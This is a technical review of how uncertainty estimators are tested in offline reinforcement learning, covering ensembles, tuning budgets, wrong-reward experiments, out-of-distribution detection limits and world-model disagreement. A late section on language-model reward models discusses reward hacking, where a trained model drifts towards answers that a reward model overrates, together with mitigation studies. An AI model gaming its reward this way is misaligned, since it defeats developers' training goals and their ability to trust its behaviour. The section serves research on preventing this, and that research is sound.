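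Ni and colleagues found further support by using a different remedy. They dropped the penalties and made the simulated paths much longer. A path of H steps gives the target

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_(H−1) + γᴴ × (estimated value at the end of the path).

At γ = 0.99, an error of 100 in the final value adds 95 to the target after 5 steps, 53 after 64 steps and 0.6 after 512. NEUBAY, which routinely simulated 64 to 512 steps, was competitive with leading pessimistic methods across 33 datasets and set new records on seven. Versions with short paths failed because of severe overestimation. NEUBAY has no penalty, but its returns still depend on ensemble disagreement, which it uses only to decide when to stop a simulated path.

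Sims and colleagues acknowledge that learned models are highly accurate on these benchmarks. In an environment that is harder to model, the penalties might mostly correct for model errors, as their designers intended.

### High returns without an ensemble estimate

The return alone can't show that an uncertainty estimator was useful if a method with no explicit uncertainty estimate gets the same return. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica et al., 2025) compared ten algorithms on nine datasets covering locomotion, mazes, a robotic hand and a simulated kitchen. No algorithm did well on all of them, but ReBRAC and IQL were the strongest overall, and neither estimates uncertainty explicitly. ReBRAC penalises actions that differ from the recorded ones, and IQL learns its values only from recorded actions. For at least some amounts of tuning, ReBRAC ranked first on five of the datasets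 and IQL on four.

MOPO and MOReL, two model-based methods that penalise ensemble uncertainty, did worse than plain imitation on every dataset outside locomotion. But so did COMBO, a model-based method without such a penalty, so the uncertainty estimates may not be the cause. Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's learned model but replaced its policy training method with ReBRAC's. The combination beat all three model-based methods on six datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three. Much of MOPO's poor performance therefore came from a part of the algorithm unrelated to uncertainty estimation.

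Methods such as CQL still use some information about what the data support. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that CQL's penalty corresponds, in theory, to an implicit uncertainty of

π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1.

An action gets a value of 9 if the policy takes it half the time but it makes up only 5% of the recorded actions in that state. The value would be the same with 20 records of the state as with 20,000, so unlike a count, it does not measure epistemic uncertainty. It can still keep the policy near the data, which is often enough for a good score on D4RL.

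In *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) replaced the ensemble with a single model that predicts the next state one number at a time, taking the earlier predictions into account. This helps when the numbers depend on each other, as the sine and cosine of a joint angle do. They reported better performance on D4RL than with ensembles.

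Their method uses no ensemble, but it still relies on an uncertainty estimate, because it penalises the variance that its single model predicts. They justify this by pointing out that D4RL's robots have deterministic dynamics, so all of the model's error is epistemic. The result shows that an ensemble is unnecessary for a high return on these tasks. It is weak evidence that the single model can identify missing data in environments with random dynamics, where the predicted variance would also include aleatoric uncertainty.

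### High returns with the wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents to study what happens when the recorded rewards are wrong. They replaced the rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the negatives of the true rewards, then measured the true return. On several Hopper and Walker2d datasets, two provably pessimistic algorithms still learned good policies, some of which outperformed policies trained on the true rewards.

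Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism and the way the data were collected. A pessimistic agent has an incentive to stay within the data for as long as possible. In the Hopper and Walker2d tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the longest recorded episodes tend to be the best. An agent that only tries to stay within the data therefore learns to keep the robot upright, and often moving forward.

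To see how this works, suppose that all rewards are 0 and that pessimism charges a penalty of 10 when the agent leaves the data. At γ = 0.99, leaving after 20 steps costs 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.2, while leaving after 500 steps costs about 0.07. The agent prefers the longer path although it has no information about the task. If every step has a reward of −1 instead, leaving after T steps costs

100 + 0.99ᵀ × (penalty − 100),

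so the agent prefers to stay only if the penalty is above 100. This is why the theory of Li and colleagues requires enough pessimism.

When training on wrong rewards, they also removed the Hopper and Walker2d transitions that end in a fall. This probably matters, because an agent with negative rewards could otherwise have learned that falling ends them.

The effect was much weaker where staying within the data gives an agent little information about how to do the task. Every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, and most agents with wrong rewards did no better than the recorded behaviour. Agents with wrong rewards also generally did worse than agents with the true rewards on the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, which contain many different ways to survive. The algorithm also mattered, as CQL failed on almost all the Walker2d datasets when the rewards were wrong.

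For an uncertainty estimator, these results limit what a high return can show. An estimator that only detects novelty could be enough to keep Hopper upright, even if it were useless for finding errors in value estimates. Li and colleagues recommend training every algorithm on wrong rewards as well, and they turn the results into a measure of how much the dataset itself helps:

best possible return / (best possible return − lowest return with wrong rewards)

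If the best possible return is 100 and the three wrong-reward agents earn 90, 80 and 75, the measure is 100/(100 − 75) = 4. It would be 1 if the worst of them earned nothing. The check would also be useful for the ant mazes, where an episode ends at the goal. Li and colleagues found a similar bias in robotic manipulation tasks whose successful recordings also end at the goal.

### How tuning changes the comparison

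Most offline RL methods have settings that researchers choose by running policies in the simulator. For MSG with 64 networks, for example, Ghasemipour and colleagues chose a k of 8 in the large ant mazes and 4 in the smaller ones. The weight of the term that favours recorded actions ranged from 0 to 1.

Doubling k for the large mazes can hide a badly scaled uncertainty estimate. Those mazes may require more caution, or the networks may have disagreed only half as much there as they should have, in which case doubling k would compensate for the error. The return is the same either way. Someone without a simulator could not know that k had to be doubled.

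A limited search over k can also make a good estimator look bad. Suppose one estimator's values are always ten times as large as another's. If the estimator with smaller values works best at k = 4, the one with larger values works best at k = 0.4. A search that tries only 4 and 8 will favour the former, although the two estimators contain the same information.

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, tuning had a very large effect. They started from MOPO, for which the original researchers had set both the penalty weight and the length of the simulated paths to either 1 or 5. These are average scores on 12 locomotion datasets:

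| Method and tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| MOPO, settings chosen for each dataset | 34.2 |
| Ensemble standard deviation and longer paths, one setting for all datasets | 49.0 |
| The better of two settings for each dataset | 57.8 |
| Automated search over four settings, including the type of penalty | 65.2 |

The second row is good evidence for the changes that Lu and colleagues made, because that result took less tuning than MOPO's. The third row shows how much tuning alone can add, since picking the better of just two settings raised the score by almost nine points. On Hopper's medium-expert data, the automated search kept MOPO's type of penalty but increased the penalty weight to 39 and the path length to 43, and used 12 networks instead of the usual seven. The score rose from 24.9 to 105.8, so the first score had badly understated how well that penalty can work.

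Trying more settings raises the reported score even when the settings make no real difference. Suppose every setting has a true average of 70 and each measurement has a standard error of 5. The best of two measurements averages 72.8 and the best of eight averages 77.1, so a method tuned over eight settings appears about four points better than an equally good one tuned over two. This is the optimiser's curse applied to settings instead of actions. The effect is too small to explain MSG's 33-point lead over IQL in the large maze with play data, but many published differences are much smaller than that.

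Jackson and colleagues argue that most published results assume an unlimited number of trial runs in the environment, which offline RL is supposed to avoid. They define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each setting, and measure its performance as follows:

1. Draw settings at random from the fixed ranges, train a policy with each (20 in their experiments) and record its returns over many episodes.
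2. Pick eight of these policies at random.
3. Simulate a user who tests them one episode at a time. A standard selection rule, the upper confidence bound, decides which policy to test next by favouring those with high average returns and those with few tests so far.
4. After each episode, record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the results.

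The result is a curve showing the performance a user could expect after 1, 10 or 100 test episodes, and it doesn't always rise with more episodes. On Hopper's medium data, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average return than others but a higher maximum, so a few lucky episodes could make them look best.

Several recent papers have adopted stricter tuning. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Jackson and colleagues' procedure and reports that its method reached 80% success after 35 test episodes in an ant maze with teleporters, close to the 84% it reached after 200. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* uses the same settings for all datasets of the same type, and calls tuning on each dataset "overly optimistic" for practical use. *Entropy-Regularized Adjoint Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*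 (2026) tunes on two tasks from each domain with the same protocol as its baselines, and keeps the search small because its method has six additional settings. These are clear improvements, but all three papers still base some choices on simulator runs or on settings that earlier researchers had found.

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* goes further and chooses settings from the dataset alone. It fits an ensemble of models to the data, then uses their predictions to estimate how well each candidate policy would do. The paper reports results similar to or better than those from tuning in the simulator. Uncertainty estimation now also affects the choice of settings, so a poor estimate would lead to a poor choice. A high return under this procedure is more convincing, because no tuning in the simulator could have corrected the estimate's scale.

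### The case for using returns

Despite these problems, returns are worth measuring because they are what users ultimately care about. A hospital would have little use for an estimator that ranks errors well if the resulting treatment policy were no better. Training a policy also tests the estimator on the errors that the policy is most likely to exploit, which a fixed list of questions can miss.

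A controlled change can also show what caused a difference in return, as the two-line change from shared to independent targets did in the ant mazes. Some tuning results also strengthen the case for MSG. In the large maze with play data, the best setting for 64 networks gave no weight to the term that favours recorded actions, so the ensemble was the only source of pessimism.

But such a comparison identifies which change raised the return without explaining why. It does not show whether independent targets gave better uncertainty estimates or only avoided excessive penalties.

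### Controls for a sound test

The first requirement is an equal tuning budget for every estimator, counted in both settings tried and test episodes. The search ranges should also allow for differences in the scale of the estimators' outputs. One way is to divide each estimator's output by its average on recorded transitions set aside for this purpose, then search the same range of k for all of them.

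A second requirement is a baseline that has no uncertainty estimate but keeps everything else, including any term that favours recorded actions. The parts it keeps should be tuned separately for the baseline. For MSG, this means setting k to 0, which removes the penalty, while keeping all 64 networks. A comparison with a single network is also useful, but it changes the number of networks as well as removing the penalty.

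The test also needs an uncertainty estimate that has the right size but no useful information, the simplest being a constant. A constant would change nothing in MSG, because it lowers every action's value equally and the targets contain no penalty. It can help considerably in methods that put the penalty into the targets. In the earlier example with ten unseen actions per state, subtracting 1.54 from every next value would remove the bias of 13.9 without identifying which actions were overvalued.

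Shuffling the uncertainty estimates is a stricter control. Each state-action pair gets another pair's estimate, so the average and spread stay the same. The assignment has to stay fixed during training, because random penalties that change at every update would average out to a constant. In model-based methods, the experimenter can restrict the shuffle to steps at the same position in their simulated paths. Uncertainty then still tends to grow along a path, so the comparison tests whether the estimator adds anything to a step count.

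Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran a similar check on the Atari game Seaquest. Their usual estimate divides the uncertainty about a state by the square root of how often the recorded policy takes the action in that state. When they replaced the state's uncertainty with a constant, deep-SPIBB still did better than it did with an ensemble trained on states and actions together. They suggest that uncertainty about states either mattered little in this game or was too poorly estimated to help.

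Suppose a full set of runs gave these invented scores:

| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| Real estimate | 75 |
| Shuffled estimate | 60 |
| No estimate | 40 |
| Real estimate, rewards set to zero | 35 |

The method gains 35 points over the baseline, but a penalty of the same size applied to the wrong actions gains 20 points. Only the remaining 15 depend on which actions the estimator flags. The low score with all rewards set to zero shows that staying within the data is not enough to do well on this task. If that score had been 70, even the 15 points might have required only novelty detection.

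Finally, researchers should score the uncertainty estimates directly against true errors, both on a fixed list of questions and on the states and actions that the trained policies choose. If the return rises but the direct scores don't improve, something other than better uncertainty estimates probably caused the rise. If the direct scores improve but the return doesn't, the learner may be unable to use the estimates, as happened with random network distillation before Nikulin and colleagues changed the design of its networks.

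Lu and colleagues did part of this. They scored six penalties against true model errors, then used an automated search to choose among them by return. The search chose the ensemble's standard deviation or variance on nine of the 12 datasets and the largest predicted variance on the other three. It never chose the two penalties that had ranked errors poorly, so the direct scores and the returns broadly agreed. However, Sims and colleagues used the same three robots in their experiments, so the chosen penalties may have raised returns partly by lowering values at edge-of-reach states. Repeating the search with a method that already corrects those values, such as RAVL, would show how much the penalties contribute by detecting model errors.

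## What carries over to other models and other kinds of change

If an uncertainty estimator gives low uncertainty to badly overvalued actions in a D4RL maze, that one result shows that this implementation doesn't always give a warning where data are missing. The idea behind the estimator could still work in another implementation. Random network distillation, for example, failed in one study and worked in another that used different networks.

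Passing the test supports only a narrow claim. Suppose a researcher deletes 20 regions from a dataset, chosen independently and at random, and the estimator detects every gap. If it missed 14% of such gaps on average, it would have only about a 5% chance of detecting all 20, so its true failure rate is probably below 14%. But this holds only for gaps chosen in the same way from the same data. The 20 successes provide very little evidence of how the estimator would perform with a different robot, a model that works from camera images, or a floor with less friction.

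### Why no detector works for every change

Testing an estimator on more kinds of gap helps, but no amount of testing could show that it detects every kind of unfamiliar input, because no estimator can. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied detectors that train only on familiar inputs and must then label a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. They call this task learnable if some method gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error as its training data grow, at a rate that holds for every situation under consideration. They proved that the task is not learnable when every situation is allowed.

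One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose a certain joint angle occurs in 10% of familiar inputs and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If a tenth of test inputs are unfamiliar, familiar inputs with this angle make up 9% of the test set and unfamiliar ones make up 3%, so "familiar" is the better label for the angle. If half are unfamiliar, the shares are 5% and 15%, and "unfamiliar" is better. The training data are the same in both cases, so the detector can't use them to choose the label.

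Out-of-distribution detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Suppose the recorded angles are 10°, 20° and 30°. An angle of 15° is familiar if the source produces every angle in between, but out-of-distribution if it produces only multiples of ten. More data would settle this case, but other sources could always have finer gaps. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that no method can handle all such sources, even if the amount of data it needs may vary from one source to another. Detection becomes learnable if unfamiliar inputs always lie at least a fixed distance from familiar ones, or if the density of either kind varies smoothly enough.

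*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for detectors that only have to rank inputs, so using the AUROC, which measures ranking, does not avoid the difficulty.

These worst-case theorems concern unfamiliar inputs rather than wrong values. They mean that any claim of reliable detection depends on an assumption about which changes can occur, but they don't show that ensembles fail on any particular robot.

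### Changes in inputs and changes in the rule

Two kinds of change can affect a model after training. In an input change, or covariate shift, the model receives states or actions that were rare or absent in the training data, such as an unexplored passage in a maze. In a rule change, or concept shift, the same state and action lead to a different outcome, for example because the floor has become slippery.

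Deleting part of a dataset produces an input change. The same simulator generates the data and runs the finished policy, so an action taken in a given state has the same consequences in both. The usual D4RL tests therefore contain no rule changes, and neither do image benchmarks that blur or recolour the pictures.

An ensemble that passes the first kind of test can fail the second for a simple reason. Let f₁ to f_N be trained networks that each predict the next state. Their disagreement is

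U(s, a) = spread of f₁(s, a), …, f_N(s, a).

This formula does not include the current floor, so if a robot takes the same action in the same state on a slippery floor, U stays the same, however wrong the predictions now are. U can change only if the slippery floor affects the networks' input. This could happen if the robot slides into states that are rare in the data, or if the networks also receive earlier steps that show how the robot has been moving.

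### The slippery-floor experiment

Khan and Šiljak gave their networks such a trace. In their simulated task, a circular pusher moves a T-shaped block. A fixed, pretrained image network turns each camera image into a list of features. A predictor takes the features of the last three frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the next action, and predicts the features of the next frame. They trained three predictors on recorded episodes and used the disagreement among them as the uncertainty estimate. A separate network converted the predicted features into a block position so they could measure the error in pixels.

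During planning, the model feeds its own predictions back as input, so that input would contain no evidence that the floor had changed. Khan and Šiljak therefore had it predict one step at a time from three real frames. They ran 200 pairs of simulations, and the two in each pair were identical until a change partway through one of them. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value without the change.

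| Change | Error in block position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, on which the block keeps sliding | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block raised from 0 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Sudden 80-pixel shove, at the step when it happens | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| New lighting, same physics | 1.04 | 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the error nearly tripled while disagreement fell by almost a quarter. An alarm that went off in 5% of unchanged runs went off in only 2% of those runs. The largest rise in disagreement came from the lighting, which had no effect on the block. (The factor of 1.04 comes from the network that reads off the position.) No estimator could have anticipated the shove, but disagreement was still only 0.74 of its normal level two steps later, when the model's input showed the displaced block.

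On familiar inputs, the same ensemble's rank correlation with the error fell from 0.56 one step ahead to 0.22 by step 15. A researcher who had tested only one-step predictions under the original conditions would have had good reason to trust the ensemble.

Khan and Šiljak traced the problem to the predictors' use of past frames. They replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removes all evidence of motion. On the slippery floor, this changed the prediction error by less than 3%, both for their own predictors and for the fully trained model released by the original developers. Replacing the earlier frames with frames from a different scene raised the error by 6–65%. The predictions therefore depended on what the earlier frames contained but hardly at all on how the block had moved between them.

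The features contained the missing information. A simple classifier could use them to tell the slippery floor from the normal one with an AUROC of 0.77. But the predictors hardly needed this information to fit the training data. The recordings had only one level of friction, and the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the current frame and the action almost determined the next frame.

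Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help, because networks that all leave out the same evidence will not disagree. This is plausible, but they did not test it. It also explains why disagreement did not rise on the slippery floor better than it explains why disagreement fell. Disagreement normally increased when the block moved more, and the block moved almost twice as far per step on the slippery floor. When they compared steps with equal movement, the fall was even larger.

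Some input changes also produced only a weak response in disagreement. By the tenth imagined step, unfamiliar sequences of actions had raised the error to 2.6 times its normal level, but had raised disagreement to only 1.2 times its normal level. By step 50, disagreement was lower for unfamiliar sequences than for familiar ones.

The experiment covers one task and three predictors, trained for about 5% as many steps as the released model. Better training could change the results, especially the alarm rates. The position readings were also imprecise, with a typical error of 4.8 pixels, compared with 7.9 for the model itself. Correcting for this made the effect of the slippery floor larger, so measurement error probably did not cause it. The result is good evidence against assuming that ensemble disagreement responds to changed physics, but it does not show how often disagreement fails to respond.

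A simple alternative, the difference between the model's prediction and the frame that arrived, did respond, doubling on the slippery floor. A robot can measure this without an ensemble, but only after taking the step.

### Turning a rule change into an input change

Friction can also raise disagreement a lot. In *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained on several offline datasets at once, each from a different version of a task. The versions might differ in friction, for example. An encoder summarises a batch of recorded transitions from one version as a short list of numbers, z. An ensemble then predicts the next state and reward from the state, the action and z.

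With z included, the networks can receive different inputs for two floors. If the robot slides further than in any training dataset, the encoder can produce a z unlike those from training. On a Hopper task, the ensemble's average variance was 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ for friction levels beyond the training range, compared with 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ inside it. The variance was therefore 13 times as high, and the standard deviation about 3.6 times. On a task where the target speed changed instead, the variance rose about fourfold.

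This fits Khan and Šiljak's explanation, since the ensemble had evidence about the rule and a reason to use it, but it doesn't prove it, because the two studies differ in almost everything else. Jeong and colleagues used joint positions and speeds rather than images, and their training data covered a range of friction levels. A kind of change that was absent from training, such as a damaged leg, might not affect z at all.

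Their method trains the policy on imagined transitions and weights each one by 1/(1 + λU), so uncertain predictions count for less. Removing this weighting lowered returns outside the training range on all six tasks where they tested the change. This supports using disagreement for this kind of extrapolation, though the evidence comes only from returns.

### Long imagined paths

Even when the rule stays the same, a model's errors can grow along an imagined path without a matching rise in disagreement. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger and colleagues studied this in a widely used type of recurrent model that plans from camera images. They trained the model on four simulated control tasks, together with an ensemble of five networks that predicted its next internal state, and compared 50-step imagined paths with what the simulator did under the same actions.

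From familiar starting states, the error in the body's position grew while disagreement stayed low. From unfamiliar states, the error also grew, but disagreement soon fell to the same low level. The model also systematically overestimated rewards along its predicted paths. By contrast, when a HalfCheetah model that used joint positions and speeds started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high.

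The study's design probably exaggerates the fall in disagreement. Berger and colleagues chose the states with the highest disagreement as their unfamiliar starting points, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, as in the optimiser's curse. Some fall was therefore likely anyway. This selection effect does not explain why the position error kept growing. The study was also not an offline test, because the models gathered data during training.

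*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested five predictors that, like Khan and Šiljak's, use features from a fixed image network. The rank correlation between disagreement and the error in the predicted features was 0.678 when the actions came from a trained policy and 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when they were random. Khan and Šiljak's 0.56 is for physical error, so it is not directly comparable with these figures. In their experiments, disagreement ranked errors in the features much better than errors in the block's position.

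In all three studies, disagreement could be informative near the training data but was much less so elsewhere. The studies differ on how its size changes along an imagined path. Berger and colleagues saw it shrink, while Khan and Šiljak saw it rise steadily over 50 steps even as it became worse at ranking errors. Vakalis found that the imagined paths moved towards the training data, but did not find the full pattern specified in advance. The drift towards familiar states may depend on the type of model. All three results are less favourable than those of Lu and colleagues, whose best estimators had correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 in models of joint positions and speeds.

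Vakalis also tested whether an improvement found with one type of model would carry over to others. With the five original predictors, averaging disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data gave a slightly better ranking of errors than disagreement alone. Vakalis then applied the same formula, unchanged, to two other types of model:

| Model type | Disagreement | Distance from the data | Average of both |
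|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 (three runs) | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
| LeWorldModel (three runs) | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

In both cases, adding the distance made the ranking slightly worse. Disagreement itself carried over, though with very different strength.

Failures did not carry over reliably either. In another test, Vakalis applied short pulses of action to a simulated running robot and compared their effects with each model's predictions. The predictions of all three LeWorldModel networks were less accurate than a prediction of no effect. None of the five original predictors failed this badly, and on a second task only one of three LeWorldModel networks did.

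Models of joint positions and speeds gave a more positive result. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) trained models on recorded data from two four-legged robots. During training, the model predicted further and further ahead, stopping whenever its five output heads disagreed by more than a set threshold. On one robot, this method matched the accuracy of training with a constant 32 steps while using 72% fewer predicted steps.

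Much of that saving did not require an uncertainty estimate. A constant length of eight steps used 66% fewer steps and had a lower error over 32 steps than the adaptive method (0.274 against 0.288). The adaptive method had the lower error over 160 steps (0.389 against 0.458). A schedule that simply lengthened the paths over time might have done as well, but Zymla and colleagues compared their method only with constant lengths.

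The five heads shared most of the network. Ensembles with this design did poorly on D4RL's ant mazes, where they had to estimate value uncertainty. Zymla and colleagues needed only a rough measure of local uncertainty on familiar data, so the two results are compatible. Monte Carlo dropout was harder to use. At dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.4, the predictions mostly stopped at the minimum of four steps, and the adaptive method clearly took effect only at 0.8.

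### Reward models for language models

Language models present a similar problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect pairs of answers and ask people which is better. A reward model learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score r, usually by assuming that

probability that people prefer answer y to y′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

A score difference of 1 therefore corresponds to a preference of about 73% for the higher-scoring answer. The language model is then trained to produce answers with high scores. If the dataset contains few answers of a certain kind and the reward model overrates them, training can push the language model towards those answers. This form of reward hacking resembles the way an offline policy comes to favour overvalued actions.

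Unlike a Q-function, the reward model learns directly from human choices, without bootstrapped targets, so its errors do not spread through its own estimates. It usually scores a whole answer at once, which makes local uncertainty more relevant than uncertainty about a long series of later states. No simulator can supply the true score, so researchers need new human judgements or a substitute for them.

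Ensembles were an early remedy. In 2023, Coste and colleagues published *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Eisenstein and colleagues were more cautious that year, writing in the subtitle of *Helping or Herding?* that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

"Herding" means that the models in an ensemble share the same mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyses when herding matters for a language model trained on an ensemble of n reward models. If the reward models' errors are unbiased, the language model's true reward approaches the best possible value as n grows, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Shared errors limit the improvement however large n becomes.

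For example, suppose every reward model overrates long answers by 1 point and also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging 100 models reduces the random part to 0.2 but leaves the overrating at 1. Subtracting a multiple of the disagreement doesn't correct the overrating, because the disagreement comes only from the random errors, which are no larger for long answers.

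*RewardUQ* (2026) compares common uncertainty estimators for reward models by their accuracy and calibration. Each estimator gives an interval around an answer's score, and a preference counts as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. The main score rewards confident correct preferences and penalises confident wrong ones:

score = C / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − F / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

Here w is the share of all preferences that the model predicts correctly, C is the share it predicts confidently and correctly, and F is the share it predicts confidently but wrongly. If w is 0.7, C is 0.35 and F is 0.06, the score is about 0.32. An equally accurate model that was confident about every prediction would still score 0.24, so the score partly measures accuracy.

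Model size and the choice of starting network had the largest effects in this comparison. Most earlier studies had started from a general language model, and *RewardUQ* suggests that they would have benefited from one already tuned for reward modelling. As with random network distillation in control tasks, differences between studies may therefore come from choices outside the estimator.

Several other 2026 papers test what happens when training uses the uncertainty:

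- *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports better calibration and less reward hacking on three preference datasets. Its method estimates the uncertainty of each reward and uses it to adjust how strongly that reward influences training.
- *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) has a language model write N answers and picks the one with the highest lower confidence bound. It trains the uncertainty estimate on one set of mathematics problems, then applies it to harder mathematics and to unrelated reasoning tasks. That makes it a test of input changes.
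- *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) returns to control tasks. It reduces rewards where either the model or the human preferences are uncertain, and reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in small grid worlds.

Less reward hacking does not by itself show that an estimator flags the right answers, for the same reasons that a higher return doesn't in offline RL. Shuffling the estimates between answers would be a useful control here too.

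Caution during offline training can also cause problems later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied reasoning models trained first on fixed data and then online against a reward ensemble. More conservative offline training, which keeps a model closer to its starting point, led to more reward hacking in the online phase. A standard D4RL test would not reveal such an effect because it includes no training after the offline phase.

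In both control tasks and reward modeling, pessimism reduces the exploitation of errors, and disagreement between networks does not reveal errors they share. But the comparison of independent and shared targets has no counterpart in reward models. The poor results of weight-sharing ensembles on the ant mazes are more relevant, since many reward ensembles consist of small heads on one pretrained model. Those results are a reason to test separate models, but they do not show that the shared design fails for language. None of these papers compares how the same estimators rank on D4RL and on preference data, so it is unknown whether success on one predicts success on the other.

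### Tests with a known source of data

A simulator can show that a Q-value was wrong, but not how uncertain the learner should have been, given its data. If a network estimates a value as 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the true value is 6, the error of 1 is consistent with that standard deviation, but it would also be consistent with a standard deviation of 1 or 4.

A synthetic test can supply the missing answer if the researcher also generates the problem itself. In the simplest case, an action's true average reward comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each recorded reward adds independent noise of the same size. After n records, the correct standard deviation for the average reward is

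1 / √(1 + n).

The correct uncertainty is 1 without data, 0.5 after three records and 0.1 after 99. An estimator that gives 0.2 after three records is overconfident by a known amount. D4RL can't provide this check because it has only one version of Hopper and doesn't define a distribution that version was drawn from.

Osband and colleagues' Neural Testbed applies this idea to neural networks. It generates training data from randomly drawn networks and scores how well a method predicts several labels jointly. Joint predictions matter because they separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a fair coin and a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails both have a 50% chance of landing heads on a single toss. The chance of two heads in two tosses is 25% for the fair coin and 50% for the other, because the first toss reveals whether that coin has two heads or two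 tails. A method that scores well only on single tosses may not distinguish randomness from a lack of knowledge.

Such a test can show whether a method's uncertainty is right, in size and kind, for problems from that source. Passing does not show that the method would do well on robots or language, whose structure may be very different. The Neural Testbed also tests only supervised prediction, so it has no bootstrapped targets that could spread errors. Offline RL tests how methods handle both that different structure and bootstrapped targets, but it has no correct uncertainty to compare against. Researchers could combine the two approaches by drawing many small environments from a known distribution, recording a fixed dataset in each and training a policy on it.

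Synthetic problems are also useful for checking a test before relying on it. Vakalis first checked the action-pulse test on synthetic systems against ten requirements set in advance. For instance, it had to distinguish a model that lacks information about the current state from one that has the information but wrongly predicts how the state will change. The test met all ten requirements, but when Vakalis later applied a version of it to three trained TD-MPC2 models, none of the main comparisons gave an interpretable result, because the relevant quantities could not be recovered accurately enough from the models' internal states.
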